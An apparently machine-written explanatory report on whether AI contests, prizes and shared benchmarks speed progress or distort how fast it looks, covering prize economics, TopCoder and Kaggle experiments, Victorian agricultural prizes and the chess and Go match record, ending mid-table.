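# Grand challenges, shared benchmarks and prizes: do they speed AI progress, and do they distort how fast it looks?

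## What focusing devices are and what they might do to the pace of progress

A focusing device is a public contest, prize, match or shared test that draws many researchers to one stated problem. Artificial intelligence has had many. Chess and Go programs have played world champions. Structural biologists have run CASP, a recurring test of protein structure prediction, since 1994. The US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, Netflix paid a million dollars for better film recommendations, and AI companies now test their systems on International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

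Researchers often credit such contests with speeding up the field, and forecasters use the results to judge how fast AI goes from beginner to expert. But scores can rise in much the same way whether a contest produces real progress or only the appearance of it.

### Matches, prizes, blind tests and benchmarks

Many focusing devices grow out of a grand challenge, which is a hard, publicly announced goal that can be checked, with or without prize money. Being checkable matters most. *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, a checklist from BCS, the British professional body for computing, includes the criterion that it will be obvious how far and when researchers have met the goal.

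In a man-machine match, a program plays a human expert at an existing game on an agreed date. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* describes the Vesuvius Challenge of 2023, which offered more than $1 million for reading a papyrus scroll that a volcano had turned to charcoal. Entrants had to decipher at least 85% of four passages.

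In a blind community experiment, teams from across a research field take the same test, and no entrant knows the answers before entries close. CASP uses protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet made public. Rosenfeld, Grefenstette and Burke argue in *A Proposal for Standardized Evaluation of Epidemiological Models* that the ultimate test of a forecasting model is the future, and that data held back from the past are a weaker check. They propose that every team send its forecasts to an outside evaluator, who would timestamp them.

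A shared benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that many groups use to compare systems. It has no closing date, but it stops being useful when it saturates, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between systems.

| Device | Reward | Deadline | Referee | Who can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man-machine match | Prestige, sometimes a purse | The date of the match | The rules of the game and a human opponent | Usually one invited program |
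| Inducement prize | Money | A closing date, or the day someone reaches the goal | The organiser, applying a published criterion | Anyone who accepts the rules |
| Blind community experiment | Standing among peers | Recurring closing dates | Assessors with answers no entrant has seen | Any research group |
| Shared benchmark | A publishable score | None | A scoring program, which researchers often run themselves | Anyone with the test files |

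These differences affect what an outsider can learn from the results. A match provides one measurement on one day. A prize with a fixed threshold gives competitors no reason to go far beyond it. A benchmark provides a steady stream of measurements, but the people who want a high score often score the results themselves.

Real cases mix the types, and people use the terms loosely. In *Competition platforms*, Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024) reserve "challenge" for a time-limited contest with a scoring metric and "competition" for one with a panel of judges, but note that Kaggle, the largest platform, calls everything a competition. They counted 367 AI contests in 2023 that offered more than $1,000 or were linked to an academic conference.

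### The common task framework

Much of machine learning uses the common task framework, in which enrolled competitors train on public data and a referee scores their entries on hidden test data.

Suppose a seed company wants software that can tell from a photograph whether a tomato leaf has blight. It publishes 10,000 photographs labelled by plant pathologists, and forty teams register. The company keeps another 2,000 labelled photographs private, runs each team's program on them and posts the percentage it gets right. A program that has only memorised the public photographs will be perfect on those but little better than chance on the private ones, so a team needs a program that works on new photographs to rank well.

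This protection weakens with use. If a program's true accuracy is 87%, luck alone will move its score on 2,000 photographs by about 0.75 percentage points either way (the standard error, √(0.87 × 0.13 / 2,000)). A team that submits 200 equally good variants and keeps the best can expect a score of about 89% without any real improvement, provided the variants make their mistakes independently. Real variants share most of their mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

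The framework applies to more than labelled photographs. Ustyuzhanin and Carlens point out that a simulated environment can replace the dataset when the task is to act, and that judges can replace the automatic score. Lists of the framework's parts vary, and Renaissance Philanthropy's has four: a formally defined task, public data in a standard format, a metric and a continuously updated leaderboard. It leaves out hidden test data, which is a serious problem if the aim is to know whether methods work on new cases. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis has proposed a fifth part, a way to generate new data on demand, which would partly fix this.

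### Crossing the human skill range

The human skill range is the span of performance from a human beginner to the best human expert at a task. Traversal speed is how quickly the best AI systems cross that range, usually stated in years. Chess is the easiest case to measure because players already have numerical ratings, called Elo. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the best human on record at 2882, and finds that programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. Top players now learn from chess programs, so the human record is probably higher than it would have been without them.

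Other domains are messier and their crossing times vary widely, from over thirty years in draughts to three years in one kind of image classification, according to AI Impacts (2020). The times depend heavily on the starting point chosen. According to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Go programs took twenty years to go from worse than children playing under a heavy handicap to better than any human, but six months to go from never having beaten a professional to beating a world champion. Recent crossings look far quicker than the one in chess. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) puts the typical interval at one to two years, though it counts from "well below expert", which may be a long way above beginner. All of these are apparent speeds based on published scores, and may differ from the speed at ordinary levels of effort or in real use.

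People study these crossings mainly because of a dispute over how quickly AI capabilities will improve once they reach human level, which forecasters call the takeoff question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes takeoff from diffusion, the rate at which existing capabilities change the economy. According to a forum discussion, *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, the width of the human range determines how long people will have between AI useful enough to matter economically and AI capable enough to be an existential danger.

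Some people expect that interval to be short. They argue that human brains are nearly identical in design, so the engineering distance from a dull person to Einstein must be tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a person. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* responds that similar brains would differ in performance anyway, because harmful mutations keep arising. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine makes it work worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to build or would be easy to improve.

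In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) looked instead at how long programs had taken to progress through the range of human skill, which was about four decades at chess and about two at backgammon. She argued that if progress through the human range is generally slow for narrow skills, it should not be much faster for a general AI made of many such skills. She also gave reasons why this might be wrong. Board games resemble one another and could all be exceptions. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware, whereas she very roughly estimated that doubling human brain size would add 300, so an AI that worked more as people do might pass through the range very quickly.

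A numerical forecast now uses the same inference. One stage of AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) runs from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to one whose research taste, meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, matches that of the best human researcher. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group estimates how fast research taste will improve by looking at other domains where AI has already moved through the range of human ability and aggregating them.

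That estimate strongly affects whether AI software could improve faster and faster without any new chips. In simplified form, this happens if M is greater than β. Here β is the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed to make AI software ten times as efficient, and M is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that the improved software provides through better research taste. M combines two estimates. The first is how much more a top researcher's taste is worth than a median researcher's, which the group got mostly from surveys. The second is how much of the range between those researchers AI covers for each tenfold gain in efficiency, which the group estimated using the past crossings.

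A factor-of-two error in traversal speed can change whether the acceleration fades or reinforces itself. In an invented example, a top researcher gets four times as much from each experiment as a median one, or about 0.6 orders of magnitude more, and β is 1. If AI covers the span from median to top once for every tenfold gain in efficiency, M is 0.6 and the acceleration fades. If it covers the span twice, M is 1.2 and the acceleration reinforces itself. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI will go from automating coding to superintelligence in less than a year.

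### Cause and sampling

It is hard to establish whether progress would have been slower without a focusing device, because nobody can rerun the history of computer chess, for example, without the matches. Advocates of contests tend to cite the progress that followed them. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that dramatic gains in speech recognition followed the evaluations DARPA started in the late 1980s, but they concede that other factors contributed. BCS describes a grand challenge as a focus for research that scientists "wish to pursue in any case". If that is right, announcing the challenge may change less than the publicity suggests.

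The domains that have contests may also not be a fair sample of all domains. A domain is focused here if it has a prominent focusing device, and unfocused if it does not. Almost every well-measured crossing comes from a focused domain, and AI Impacts warns that most of its own early examples, including the ones it knows best, are board games. Organisers can only run a contest on a problem they can state precisely and score, which rules out much of what people do for a living. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found results in mathematics and coding competitions particularly compelling evidence. Another described "model spikiness", with systems excellent at mathematics and much weaker at creative writing. They can both be right, but a forecaster who considers only the competition results will be extrapolating from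 the areas where models are strongest.

A focusing device can speed up progress without distorting how fast it looks, and vice versa. A prize might have no effect on progress and still bias the sample, because its organisers chose a problem that was about to be solved. A contest might greatly speed up progress in its domain without misleading anyone, as long as the domain being forecast will get the same treatment. Research taste is hard to classify because it has no Elo rating or championship, yet AI companies have every reason to put effort into it.

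Renaissance Philanthropy quotes a statistician's claim that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially the fields where people applied the common task framework systematically. If so, the framework may have produced the successes, people may have applied it where success was within reach, or success elsewhere may have gone unnoticed because there was no score to show it.

### Five channels

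A focusing device could affect progress, or the record of progress, through at least five channels.

- It may bring more effort to a problem. BCS says the main barrier to faster progress on a grand challenge is often a shortage of suitable scientists, though a contest that lures them away from other problems will slow those down.
- It may give researchers better information about what works, so that they drop weak methods sooner and copy strong ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that speech researchers exchanged information more easily once they had common tasks and metrics.
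- Organisers may choose problems that were already ripe. A field's maturity is a precondition for a grand challenge in the BCS criteria, but so is a goal that people formulated long ago and have still not reached, which would tilt the choice towards stubborn problems.
- Gains may stay confined to the test. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates expert-level benchmark performance from expert-level usefulness in the real world, and a contest may buy the former without the latter.
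- Recording may start earlier, while AI is still bad at the task, so that a long crossing shows up in full. Elsewhere, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found for some tasks, people test machines only against experts, and the slow early years leave no trace.

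## The economics of prizes: theory, and the experiments that test it

In a standard economic model of how prizes attract effort, each entrant chooses how much to spend, and its chance of winning equals its share of total spending. An entrant who spends $100,000 when all entrants together spend $400,000 has a one-in-four chance. The winner takes the whole prize, and nobody gets their spending back.

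### What a purse buys

An entrant who spends x competing for a prize worth V, against rivals who spend R in total, has an expected profit of V·x/(x + R) − x. The entrant maximizes this profit by spending until one more dollar raises expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when V·R/(x + R)² = 1. If all n entrants are alike, they spend the same amount, so R = (n − 1)x and x = (n − 1)V/n².

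With a prize of $1 million and two entrants, each spends $250,000 and the sponsor gets $500,000 worth of work. With ten entrants, each spends only $90,000, because the chance of winning is lower, but together they spend $900,000. For n entrants and a prize of V, total spending is (n − 1)V/n, which approaches V as more people enter but never reaches it. According to the model, then, the sponsor always pays more than the entrants spend on the work, and much of that work is duplicated.

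Real entrants often spend far more between them than the prize money. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, note that 26 teams together spent over $100 million competing for the $10 million X Prize for suborbital spaceflight. If the model is otherwise right, winning must have been worth at least $104 million to each team (100 × 26/25), so the prize money was less than a tenth of the value of winning. Teams in DARPA's desert races also spent more in total than the prize money.

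Fame, jobs and later sales can make up the difference. Brunt and colleagues studied farm machinery makers who competed at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's shows. In 1848 the makers complained that even a winner's prize did not cover the costs, but the Society's approval was powerful advertising. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, describe similar rewards on TopCoder, where programmers compete to write software. Google, Intel and other companies encourage some job applicants to get a TopCoder rating. Only about a third of the platform's algorithm contests pay cash, and its managers see little difference in performance between paid and unpaid contests. Some overspending may also come from overconfidence, which the model leaves out by assuming that entrants know their odds.

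The size of a prize is therefore a poor guide to how much effort a contest attracts. A shared benchmark with no prize money could draw more spending than a contest with a large prize if a high score helps a company sell its product.

### More entrants or more effort

A sponsor who does not know which approach will work cares about the best entry, not the average one. If the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 independent entries will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 entrants to 100 therefore adds one standard deviation, but the next 900 entrants add only 0.7.

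For a $1 million prize, the effort model and the search model give these figures:

| Entrants | Each spends | All spend together | Expected best entry, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $250,000 | $500,000 | 0.6 |
| 10 | $90,000 | $900,000 | 1.5 |
| 100 | $9,900 | $990,000 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | $999 | $999,000 | 3.2 |

The last column leaves out the fall in the mean that should occur as each entrant spends less. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combines both effects in one model, where either can dominate. A few well-motivated entrants should do best when a known method works and only needs diligent execution, while a large field should do best when nobody knows what will work. Before that paper, economists had mostly advised sponsors to limit entry, and some models put the ideal number of competitors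 at two.

The gains from search also depend on entrants trying different things. A thousand teams that download the same published code and change a few settings are closer to one independent attempt than to a thousand.

Search also affects how fast progress looks. If a contest grows from ten independent entrants to a thousand, the expected record rises by 1.7 standard deviations even if the typical entrant is no better. The winning program really is better, unlike one that gets a lucky score on a small test set. But a forecaster who treats the record as a measure of what ordinary effort can achieve will overestimate how far the field has moved.

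Boudreau and colleagues tested the trade-off on TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007. Each contest gave programmers 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their answers for correctness and speed. TopCoder divided the hundreds of entrants into "rooms" of up to 20 people who competed against one another. Some people signed up but never appeared, so rooms working on the same problem at the same time had different numbers of competitors, nearly always between 15 and 20. The absentees had not seen the problem or their rivals' names, so the differences in room size were close to random. The data included 9,661 results from rooms working on 645 problems.

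Each extra competitor lowered a room's average score by about 4.6 points, compared with a typical average of 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The typical entrant did worse in a larger room, as the effort model predicts, but having more entrants made up for most of the loss at the top.

The effect of adding competitors depended on the kind of problem. TopCoder's staff label each problem with the areas of knowledge it draws on, and problems from a single area usually have a standard solution. In one, competitors had to calculate how many playing cards it would take to build an overhanging bridge of a given length, and 82% of submissions were correct. On single-area problems, each extra competitor lowered the top score by 5.5 points. Problems that combine areas are less predictable. Of the 338 people who opened a basketball puzzle involving geometry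 and graph theory, 47 solved it. On problems like that, each extra competitor raised the top score by about 2.2 points.

The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the gain of 2.2 points may not be. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way, if the two estimates are roughly independent. The problems were short puzzles that TopCoder's own staff had already solved, and the rooms varied little in size. The results are therefore good evidence that crowds help more when the right approach is uncertain, but weak evidence about the effect of thousands of people joining a problem that takes years.

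### Rewarding what the referee can score

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If the employer pays more for the measured part, the worker gives up more pay for each hour spent on the rest, and so moves effort away from it. When the unmeasured part matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

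An invented example shows how far a prize can shift effort toward what it scores. A team has 100 hours to divide between a program's accuracy, which a contest scores, and its reliability in daily use, which the contest ignores but the team cares about. Suppose the team values a hours on accuracy at w√a and u hours on reliability at k√u, where w and k measure how much it cares about each. The best split is then a/u = (w/k)². If the team cares equally about both, it spends 50 hours on each. If a prize doubles w, it spends 80 hours on accuracy and 20 on reliability.

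The loss would be smaller if the prize also made the team work longer, and there might be none if work on accuracy also improved reliability. So the theory doesn't settle whether contests in general damage the work they don't score, but it is a reason to look for damage in qualities that compete with the score for the same people's time.

The main contest experiments do little to measure this damage, because the researchers judged success mostly by the same scores that the contests rewarded. However, Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, warn that entrants will probably find and exploit any accidental pattern in the test data that correlates with a high score. Their contest scored entries on one hidden dataset while it was running and on another for the final result.

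### Bringing in outsiders

That contest dealt with a problem in immunology. Immune cells build antibody genes by joining shorter gene segments, often with insertions, deletions and mutations, and researchers want to know which segments each gene came from. The organisers, several of them at Harvard, removed all the biology from the problem. They told entrants that each string of letters consisted of three shorter strings, one from each of three known sets, with some letters changed. Entrants had to write a program that could identify the pieces in 100,000 such strings quickly and accurately.

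The contest ran on TopCoder for two weeks with a prize pool of $6,000. Of the 733 people who signed up, 122 submitted programs, and none of them was a computational biologist. Thirty of their programs were more accurate than one based on MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health, and 16 beat software that one of the researchers had written for this problem. Eight reached 80% accuracy, close to the maximum possible with these data. On a million sequences, the three fastest took 16 seconds, against 2,845 seconds for the researcher's software and 15,623 for MegaBLAST.

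The entrants reported 2,684 hours of work, so the sponsor paid about $2.24 an hour. That figure excludes the work of restating the problem, building the test data and designing the score, which took people who understood both the biology and the contest platform. Restating the problem may have been the hard part, because it turned a question in immunology, where the entrants were outsiders, into one about matching strings, which was their own field.

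There was also no comparison group. If the medical school had hired two good programmers for a month and given them the simplified problem, they might have done as well. MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool, so a program written for one narrow task ought to be faster. The contest shows that outsiders can greatly improve on what specialists were using, but not how much of the improvement was due to the prize.

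Other evidence suggests the result was not a one-off. Boudreau and colleagues cite research on InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems, which found that solvers were more likely to succeed when a problem was further from their own field. *Advancing Computational Biology and Bioinformatics Research Through Open Innovation Competitions* (2019) describes three more biology contests whose winners beat established algorithms. But the paper presents these contests as highlights, so they don't show how often such contests fail.

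### What entrants learn from one another

The immunology contest was also an experiment. Boudreau and Lakhani, who published the results in 2015, had divided the 733 people into three groups of equal size and similar skill. In the closed group, people could see one another's scores but not one another's programs. In the open group, everyone could read and copy each program as soon as it was submitted. Half of the open group's prize money went to those who wrote the best programs, and half to the people whose earlier work they credited. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

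| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score that the top tenth reached | 47 | 61 | 94 |

Sharing discouraged people from entering, as expected if they could not keep the benefit of a good idea. But the open group produced the best program with the fewest entrants and the fewest approaches, the opposite of what the simple search model predicts. That model treats entries as separate draws, whereas entrants in the open group built on one another's work. Of the 33 entrants, 30 read other people's code, and together they opened 1,024 programs.

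Each arrangement had only one trial, so a single gifted programmer in the open group, whose code everyone else copied, could have produced much of the difference. The mixed group's results fall between the other two groups' on every row of the table, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The problem also suited sharing because programmers could improve their programs in small steps and see at once from the score whether a change had helped. If the first promising approach to a problem is a dead end, everyone in an open group might follow it.

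Many contests share teams' scores but not their methods. Seeing a leaderboard may lead a team that is far behind to give up, or prompt a team that thought it had done enough to keep working. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined 57 Kaggle contests with an average prize of about $30,000 and an average of 894 teams. All of these contests had leaderboards, so the researchers modeled how teams decide whether to submit again or quit, fitted the model to the contest records and simulated the same contests with the leaderboard hidden.

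In the simulations, a leaderboard on average increased submissions by about 21%, mostly from the stronger teams, and raised the best score by 1.7%. The much smaller gain in the best score is consistent with diminishing returns to extra attempts. In about a fifth of the contests, however, the model predicts a lower best score with a leaderboard than without one.

Because those figures depend on the model, Lemus and Marshall also ran a randomised trial. They recruited 220 students for 44 ten-day contests, each with five invited players and a $50 gift card for the most accurate predictions. Half of the contests had a leaderboard. These received about 39 submissions each, compared with 8 in the others, and their best scores were higher by about 30% of the overall average.

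The trial confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. When five students compete for a gift card, the leaderboard may provide most of the motivation. Large Kaggle contests also motivate competitors with substantial prize money and a chance to build their reputations, which probably explains why the simulated effect there is so much smaller. Kaggle ranks teams during a contest on one part of the hidden data and chooses the winners on another, to limit the reward for tuning a program to the leaderboard.

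In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2025) note that sponsors usually award all the prize money according to the final ranking, although they can watch the contest unfold, and propose prizes that depend on what happens during the contest. In their 2023 working paper on the same study, they report that such prizes can significantly improve results, both in a model of contests and in a randomised trial.

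### A century of agricultural prizes

Online contests are good for studying what entrants do, but they end too soon to reveal much about invention in the wider economy. Brunt and colleagues therefore studied the Royal Agricultural Society's annual shows, which awarded prizes for farm machinery. Between 1839 and 1939, inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements and won 1,986 awards. The Society normally announced a year in advance which kinds of machine it would reward. Its engineers tested the entries, and they tested harvesting machines on working farms.

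The researchers sorted the machines into twelve categories and compared each category's entries and patents between years with more prizes and years with fewer. Over the century, doubling a category's prize money raised entries by about 7%, and each additional medal raised them by about 12%. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. This fits the idea that inventors wanted the Society's approval more than its money.

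Entry counts measure only participation, so the researchers used British patents to measure invention, including patents by people who never entered a show. They found no clear effect of prizes on patenting over the full century. But the Society could choose what to reward, and it may have favoured technologies that were already advancing quickly.

From 1856 to 1872 the Society awarded prizes on a three-year rotation it had fixed in 1855, so the prizes could not follow the latest developments. It rewarded equipment for tillage and drainage one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle food in the third. During those years, each additional medal was associated with about 8% more patents in its category, and about 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, a sign that they were worth something. Doubling the prize money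 raised patenting by less than 1%.

The figures for renewed patents are less reliable than they look, because they weaken when the researchers also account for prize money. Only the rotation years show a clear effect. Brunt and colleagues have a good reason to trust those years more, but their case depends on 17 years out of a hundred.

Medals may have worked partly by drawing other inventors' attention to the winning technologies. *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (Moser and Nicholas, 2013) studied the Crystal Palace Exhibition of 1851 in London, where judges gave awards to the best exhibits. After the exhibition, US patenting in the winning technologies rose by 40% compared with the other exhibits, even after allowing for earlier trends in each technology and for patent quality. Moser and Nicholas compared this rise with patenting in technologies featured on the front page of *Scientific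 American*, and concluded that publicity may be an important part of how such prizes work. However, these prizes were awarded for finished work, not promised in advance for reaching a stated goal. They are evidence about the effects of attention, and a famous match or benchmark result might have similar effects without any prize.

Other historical evidence is less favourable. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, finds that people with commercially valuable inventions usually patented them and ignored the prizes. The Society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose. The agricultural society allowed both, which may be why its prizes did better. Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, found flaws in the design and administration of awards in Britain, France and the United States that help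 explain why governments lost interest in them. Brunt and colleagues describe a dispute over Britain's prize for measuring longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s but had to wait until 1773 for part of the money, after a bitter disagreement over the conditions.

### Whether prizes add invention or move it

The experiments and the historical studies leave little doubt that prizes can direct effort towards a stated problem and bring in people who would not otherwise have worked on it. The field as a whole gains less if those people came from its other problems, as when a prize for harvesters draws engineers away from designing ploughs.

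Brunt and colleagues looked for such moves among inventors who appeared in their records more than once. Of the 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation years, 95 changed category, but they were no more likely to move into a category when it had prizes. Inventors who never entered the shows also patented more in categories with gold medals. The researchers concluded in 2011 that redirected effort could not explain the increase in patents. In the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) concluded more cautiously that redirected effort could explain only part of the increase.

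The caution seems right, because so few people changed category that the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The test also measured only moves from one kind of farm machine to another, so it would not detect an engineer who gave up work on textile machinery to design a reaper.

Inventors can also time their work to coincide with a prize, which Brunt and colleagues acknowledge as a possible bias. Suppose a category would normally produce 100 patents a year, and its prize is offered every third year. If inventors hold back 6 patents in each of the two years without a prize and file them in the prize year, the counts are 94, 94 and 112. The prize year then has 19% more patents than each of the others, about the same as the estimated effect of a medal on renewed patents, but the three-year total is still 300. The study also underestimates the effect of prizes in some ways, because it leaves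 out inventions that nobody patented, patents that inventors filed in other years because of a prize, and later inventions that built on the winners.

The Society's medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities even in a single case. The Society offered the gold medal after its representative saw Cyrus McCormick's American harvesters binding corn automatically at an exhibition in Philadelphia in 1876. In 1877 the judges withheld it because no entry, including McCormick's, worked well enough, and in 1878 an improved McCormick machine won. The medal may have hastened the improvement or brought the machine to British farms sooner, but McCormick's machines were already binding corn before the Society offered it.

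To find out whether prizes raise a field's long-run pace, researchers would need to follow similar fields for decades, assign prizes to some of them nearly at random, and measure the work entrants set aside to compete. The agricultural rotation comes closest, but every category had a turn at receiving prizes, so there was no comparison group without them. Researchers can assign leaderboards and sharing rules at random in the online experiments, but these last days or weeks, and none of them measures the work entrants set aside.

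## Case record: man-machine matches in chess and Go

Programs have competed at chess and Go for decades, far longer than any of the online contests lasted, and both games have established measures of playing strength. Their records can therefore show, at least roughly, whether programs improved faster after somebody offered a prize or arranged a match.

### From the Levy bet to Deep Blue

In 1968 David Levy, a strong Scottish chess player, bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years. He wagered £500, then worth $1,250, against John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*). Their host that evening, the computer scientist Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

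Levy played no formal match for the first nine years of the bet. According to Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in one before 1977 because no program was good enough. In March of that year, Carnegie Mellon (1977) announced a match at the university, with Levy alone at a terminal and spectators following on closed-circuit television. Levy won that match, and in 1978 he won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7.

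Programs played one another far more often. Chess Programming Wiki dates the North American computer championship to 1970 and the world championship to 1974.

The Fredkin Prize followed in 1980. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) describes its offer of $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. Chess Programming Wiki also lists two smaller awards. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories won $5,000 for Belle, the first machine to reach master strength, and five Carnegie Mellon students won $10,000 for Deep Thought. Accounts differ on whether the $10,000 was for international master or grandmaster strength, but the rules required a performance rating above 2500 over 25 consecutive games, which is grandmaster standard.

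Deep Thought improved quickly. *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* (Berliner, 1989) reports that the machine tied for eighteenth place at the US Open in August 1988 despite hardware and software bugs. Later that year it beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen and tied for first place in a California tournament. *Time* noted that the machine was less than a year old.

IBM began its own chess programme in late 1989, drawn by the recognition that beating the world champion would bring, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The resulting machine, Deep Blue, lost to Garry Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and beat him 3½–2½ in 1997, winning its builders the $100,000 prize.

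The ratings below come mainly from Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, and from AI Impacts.

| Year | Program | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | about 800 | A later chart that gives no source |
| Early 1980s | Belle, Cray Blitz | just over 2200 | Provisional tournament ratings |
| 1988 | Hitech | over 2400 | Tournament rating |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | 2552 | Tournament rating |
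| 1997 | Deep Blue | 2850, give or take 190 | Quality of its moves against Kasparov |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | Games against other programs |
| 2020 | Best program on the Swedish list | 3558 | Games against other programs |

### Whether the chess curve bends

If Belle reached 2200 in about 1982, the best computer rating had risen by 1,400 points in the previous 25 years, or 56 points a year. Over the next six years, with the Fredkin Prize on offer, it rose by about 350 points, or 59 a year. Moving Belle's date by a year in either direction changes the second figure to 50 or 70, so there is no clear change in the rate of improvement after 1980.

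This is a weak test because the starting figure is doubtful and equal gains in rating may not be equally hard. If each 100 points took more work than the last, a steady climb could reflect growing effort, and the prize might have attracted some of that effort.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association has more consistent data because it plays programs against one another on standard hardware. Its list starts at 1631 in 1984, according to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The best rating then rose by about 58 points a year until 2006, and by 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps on the list between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equaled about four years of ordinary progress, partly because the association switched to faster computers.

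That list can't isolate the effect of the Fredkin Prize, because it starts four years too late and covers only programs on ordinary computers. It shows that progress continued long after the prize had ended and programs had overtaken every human player. However, programs still competed with one another, so chess never became an unfocused domain.

The effect of IBM's entry is even harder to see in the ratings. Regan estimated the strength of famous machines by comparing their moves with the choices of a strong later program. On this measure, Deep Thought played at 2780 in a 1988 tournament, give or take 230, and Deep Blue played at 2850 in its six-game match in 1997. A match that short provides very little evidence of a trend, and the 70-point difference between the two estimates has a margin of error of about 300 points, more than five years of progress at the usual pace.

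### Faster computers and better programs

The chess programs that won tournaments from the 1970s onwards used minimax search. Such a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores each final position, for example by counting 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen. It then works backwards, assuming each player will choose their best move.

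A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking d moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means scoring about 35^d positions. With alpha-beta pruning, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it has already examined. At best, this cuts the number of positions to about (√35)^d, or roughly 6^d. A computer six times as fast can therefore look one move further ahead in the same time.

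Thompson measured the value of greater search depth by playing versions of Belle against each other. Regan reports that each extra move of depth added about 200 rating points, although a follow-up experiment found smaller gains beyond a depth of seven. The programmer's own skill at chess mattered less. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013), Newborn, who organised computer chess tournaments, calls Feng-hsiung Hsu, the head of the Deep Blue program, "just a fair chess player". The interviewer mentions that Thompson had given up chess in sixth grade.

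If computer speed doubles every two years, it increases sixfold in just over five years, which would add nearly 40 points a year. Grace's figure of 30 to 60 points per doubling implies 15 to 30 points a year. On these estimates, ordinary hardware improvements would explain a quarter to two-thirds of the long-term rise.

Better software explains much of the rest. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* tests old and new versions of Stockfish, a leading program, and attributes 50–70% of recent gains to algorithms. Regan also describes a 2014 experiment in which a then-current program running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast.

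*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) studied five uses of computing, including chess and Go, and found that designers had spent heavily to increase computing power faster than hardware improved. A match against a world champion gives a company a reason to spend that money. Ensmenger says IBM spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue, which used 480 custom chips to examine 200 million positions a second.

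Later matches suggest that IBM's money may have brought the champion's defeat forward by five to nine years. Deep Fritz, a program that ran on off-the-shelf hardware, drew an eight-game match in 2002 with Vladimir Kramnik, one of Kasparov's successors as world champion, and beat him 4–2 in 2006. The estimate covers only the effect of IBM's final push, because Deep Fritz also benefited from decades of computer tournaments.

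### A million dollars for Go

Go had much more prize money. A foundation set up by the Taiwanese businessman Ing Chang-ki sponsored an annual championship for Go programs. According to computer-go.info's *Ing 1985*, the first championship had eight entrants and a top prize of $2,500, and was played on a small 9-by-9 board.

The foundation later offered far larger sums for beating humans. According to Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, the top prize was 40 million New Taiwan dollars, about US$1.6 million, for beating a top professional in a best-of-seven match. Smaller prizes went to programs that beat local youth champions, typically about twelve years old, after receiving a handicap of free moves at the start of the game.

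| Free moves for the program | Prize (NT$) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100,000 | Goliath won in 1991 |
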